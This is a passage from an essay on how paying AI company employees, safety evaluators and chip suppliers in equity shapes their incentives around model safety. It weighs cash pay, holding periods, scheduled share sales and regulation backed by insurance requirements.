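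In return, the company gets an employee who doesn't care whether her shares are worth $2 million or $10 million, but still wants them to rise from $500,000 to $2 million. Weiss argues that unusual terms like these may put off the investors and staff a company needs to develop AI responsibly, which would harm the public as well as the company.

### Paying more in cash

Paying staff and suppliers in cash means their income doesn't depend on the share price, but young companies can rarely afford it. The Decoder's *OpenAI drops equity waiting period to encourage risk-taking* reports that OpenAI expected to spend about $6 billion on stock pay in a year, nearly half its projected revenue. Paying that in cash would have taken money it needed for computing power.

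Anthropic can now better afford to pay its staff in cash. Giving each of its 5,300 employees $1.5 million a year, about the average value of OpenAI's stock pay per employee in 2025, would cost $8 billion a year. That is about 12 per cent of Anthropic's yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate and 3 per cent of the roughly $249 billion it had after its listing.

A listed company can pay its staff in cash without having savings. It can sell $8 billion of new shares to investors and pay staff with the money. If it sells at the market price, this dilutes existing owners no more than giving the shares to staff would. Lack of cash is no longer a reason for Anthropic to pay in equity.

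A company still has other reasons to pay staff in shares. Unvested shares keep people from leaving, although deferred cash can do that too. An engineer with a $1 million cash bonus that vests evenly over four years would give up $500,000 by leaving after two, whatever the share price. Recruiting without shares is harder, because people who think AI companies will keep growing would rather have shares than the same amount in cash, and those who know the technology best may be the most confident of that growth.

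Paying staff in cash from now on would also leave them with the shares they already have. Anthropic's employees hold $232 billion in shares, and buying them out would use nearly all of the company's money and leave it unable to pay for its computing power. Staff who are owed deferred cash have little interest in a higher share price, but they care a great deal about whether the company survives to pay them, so they might well have signed the 2023 letter against OpenAI's board.

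A company can start with the few people whose judgement matters most for safety. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that staff who decide whether a model is safe to release can lose huge sums if they say no. It proposes paying these evaluators only in cash. Paying 200 evaluators $1.5 million each would cost $300 million a year, which a large AI company could easily afford. A commenter objected that companies may not have the cash, but that objection is much stronger against paying all staff this way than against paying 200 people.

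Evaluators who already own shares would have to sell them, or the change would have little effect for years. Their managers would still own shares and could overrule them. The proposal therefore works best if the evaluators report to a body that can block a release, such as the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee.

People without equity are also easier to believe. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) interviewed Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic after four months, warning that AI could kill everyone. Staff there had to stay six months before any stock vested, so Coxon left with none and could say that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". An evaluator paid in cash could say the same while still employed, and her approval of a model would be as credible as her warnings.

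### Longer holding periods and regular sales

A company that keeps paying in shares can make staff wait longer before selling them, which makes staff care about problems that take time to appear. Suppose releasing a model early would raise the share price from $80 to $100 now, with an even chance of an accident within three years that would cut it to $40. An engineer who can sell at once wants the early release. If she has to hold her shares for three years, she expects them to be worth $70 on average, so she would rather keep the price at $80. This works only for harms that lower the share price. If the company never has to pay for the damage it does to others, she can ignore that damage however long she holds her shares.

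Employees have good reason to dislike long holding periods. Pau writes in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* that shares in the chip maker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt the staff who had kept theirs. Competition for staff also pushes companies toward shorter waits, as when OpenAI dropped its vesting cliff. Walker doubts that most startups will copy the change, but OpenAI's direct rivals recruit the same people. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reports that Anthropic at least considered unusually long restrictions on sales after its listing.

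Regular sales solve a different problem: how much employees earn from their shares can depend too heavily on the price on a single day. An employee who sells 48,000 shares in a single tender loses $960,000 if a safety delay temporarily lowers the price by $20. If she instead sells 4,000 shares every quarter for three years, and the price recovers before the next sale, she loses $80,000.

In the United States, employees of listed companies can set up plans that schedule their share sales in advance, partly to avoid accusations of insider trading. AskFuzz's *Anthropic may mandate employee stock sale plans post IPO* describes a Reuters report that Anthropic might require such plans for all staff, because even an ordinary engineer may know something important about an unreleased model. Requiring them would stop employees from timing their sales around a launch and cost the company very little,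 but it wouldn't reduce how much employees gain from a lasting rise in the share price.

A company could require executives to hold their shares for a long time, because their wealth should depend on the results of their decisions. Safety staff should have as little financial interest in the share price as possible, so the company could let them sell shares at regular intervals to gradually reduce their stake.

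### Paying suppliers without giving them shares

Suppliers already accept cash for most of what they sell, so a company with enough money can stop giving them shares or accepting their investments. It would lose some cheap funding, and a supplier might reserve scarce chips for customers in which it owned a stake. Anthropic could afford to refuse new investments from suppliers, but it can't easily undo past ones. At Amazon's own valuation from September 2026, buying back its stake alone would cost slightly more than buying out the entire staff. Anthropic's non-voting shares limit what suppliers can do with their stakes, but not how much they gain when the share price rises.

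OpenAI and Anthropic both now buy computing power from several companies, which gives each supplier less leverage over them. They would be more independent if some of those suppliers owned no shares in them. For example, if a supplier with no stake provided 20 per cent of a developer's computing power, and that was enough to keep serving the developer's most important customers, its board could withstand a dispute with its largest shareholder-supplier for some time. The developer would have to pay to make its software run on the independent supplier's chips, and would probably get a smaller discount from its other suppliers.

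Paying in cash removes a supplier's interest in the developer's share price, but not its interest in selling the developer more computing power.

### What happens when only one company changes

Most of these proposals become more expensive when competitors don't adopt them. Suppose a company replaces each employee's $1 million of shares a year with $1 million in cash. If a rival still offers $1 million of shares, and engineers expect them to double, the company has to pay $2 million in cash to match that offer. For 5,300 employees, the extra $1 million each comes to $5.3 billion a year.

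If the company doesn't pay the difference, the first people to leave will probably be those who care most about money or worry least about AI's dangers. The remaining staff might be more committed, but the product might be weaker if some of the company's best engineers left. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter warns that departing employees may go to "dirty" competitors that pay more and attach fewer conditions, and that investors may move their money there too.

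If every AI company paid only in cash, none would need to match a rival's offer of shares. But the companies can't just agree to do this, because American antitrust law generally forbids competing employers from agreeing on what they pay. They would need a law, or at least the government's permission.

### The argument for regulation

Tallarita and the *Harvard Law Review* chapter both conclude that society can't rely on companies to restrain themselves. Every scheme in this section needs founders who want it, investors who accept it and staff who don't leave because of it, but a law applies to companies whether or not their owners care about safety. The chapter quotes Tallarita comparing the controls AI needs to those on nuclear proliferation and biological hazards, where governments don't leave safety to corporate boards.

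Regulation can also change what shareholders want, but making a company pay for the damage it does may not be enough. In the earlier example of a risky launch, a company worth $10 billion had a 60 per cent chance of doubling its value and a 40 per cent chance of an accident that would leave it worth $1 billion and do $10 billion of damage to outsiders. If a law made the company pay for that damage, it could pay only the $1 billion it had left after the accident. The launch would still leave the company worth $12 billion on average, which is more than its current $10 billion, so its owners would still want to go ahead.

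If the law also required the company to insure itself against the full damage before launching, an insurer that estimated the risk correctly would charge at least $4 billion. The launch would be worth at most $8.4 billion to the owners on average, which is less than they would get by waiting, so employees with ordinary shares would have a financial reason to support the safety tests. However, no insurer could estimate or pay for the damage from the worst risks, so a government may have to approve dangerous models before their release.

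Companies may try to weaken such laws, and equity-paid staff and suppliers who can pressure a board can also lobby a legislature. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, reviews how companies have profited from earlier transformative technologies. He argues that society will need outside regulation of AI too, and that companies must not be free to undermine it.

Regulators would also face the measurement problem that makes safety-linked pay difficult. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, June 2026) analysed OpenAI's proposed regulatory framework. It found that the proposal explained in detail how federal law would override state law, but gave much less detail on how to measure risks, where to set the thresholds and who would assess the models. It also found that most of what the system would need "has yet to be built".

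Even Tallarita accepts that good corporate governance can help "in the transitional phase", as quoted in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), and this is the best reason to keep improving how companies are designed. That phase has continued for the three years since the article came out, while companies have released many generations of models. Some of the changes are also cheap enough for one company to make alone, especially paying risk evaluators in cash and spreading out share sales. They would remain useful under a good law, because a regulator would probably start from the company's own test results, and could trust them more if the people who ran the tests held no shares in the company.
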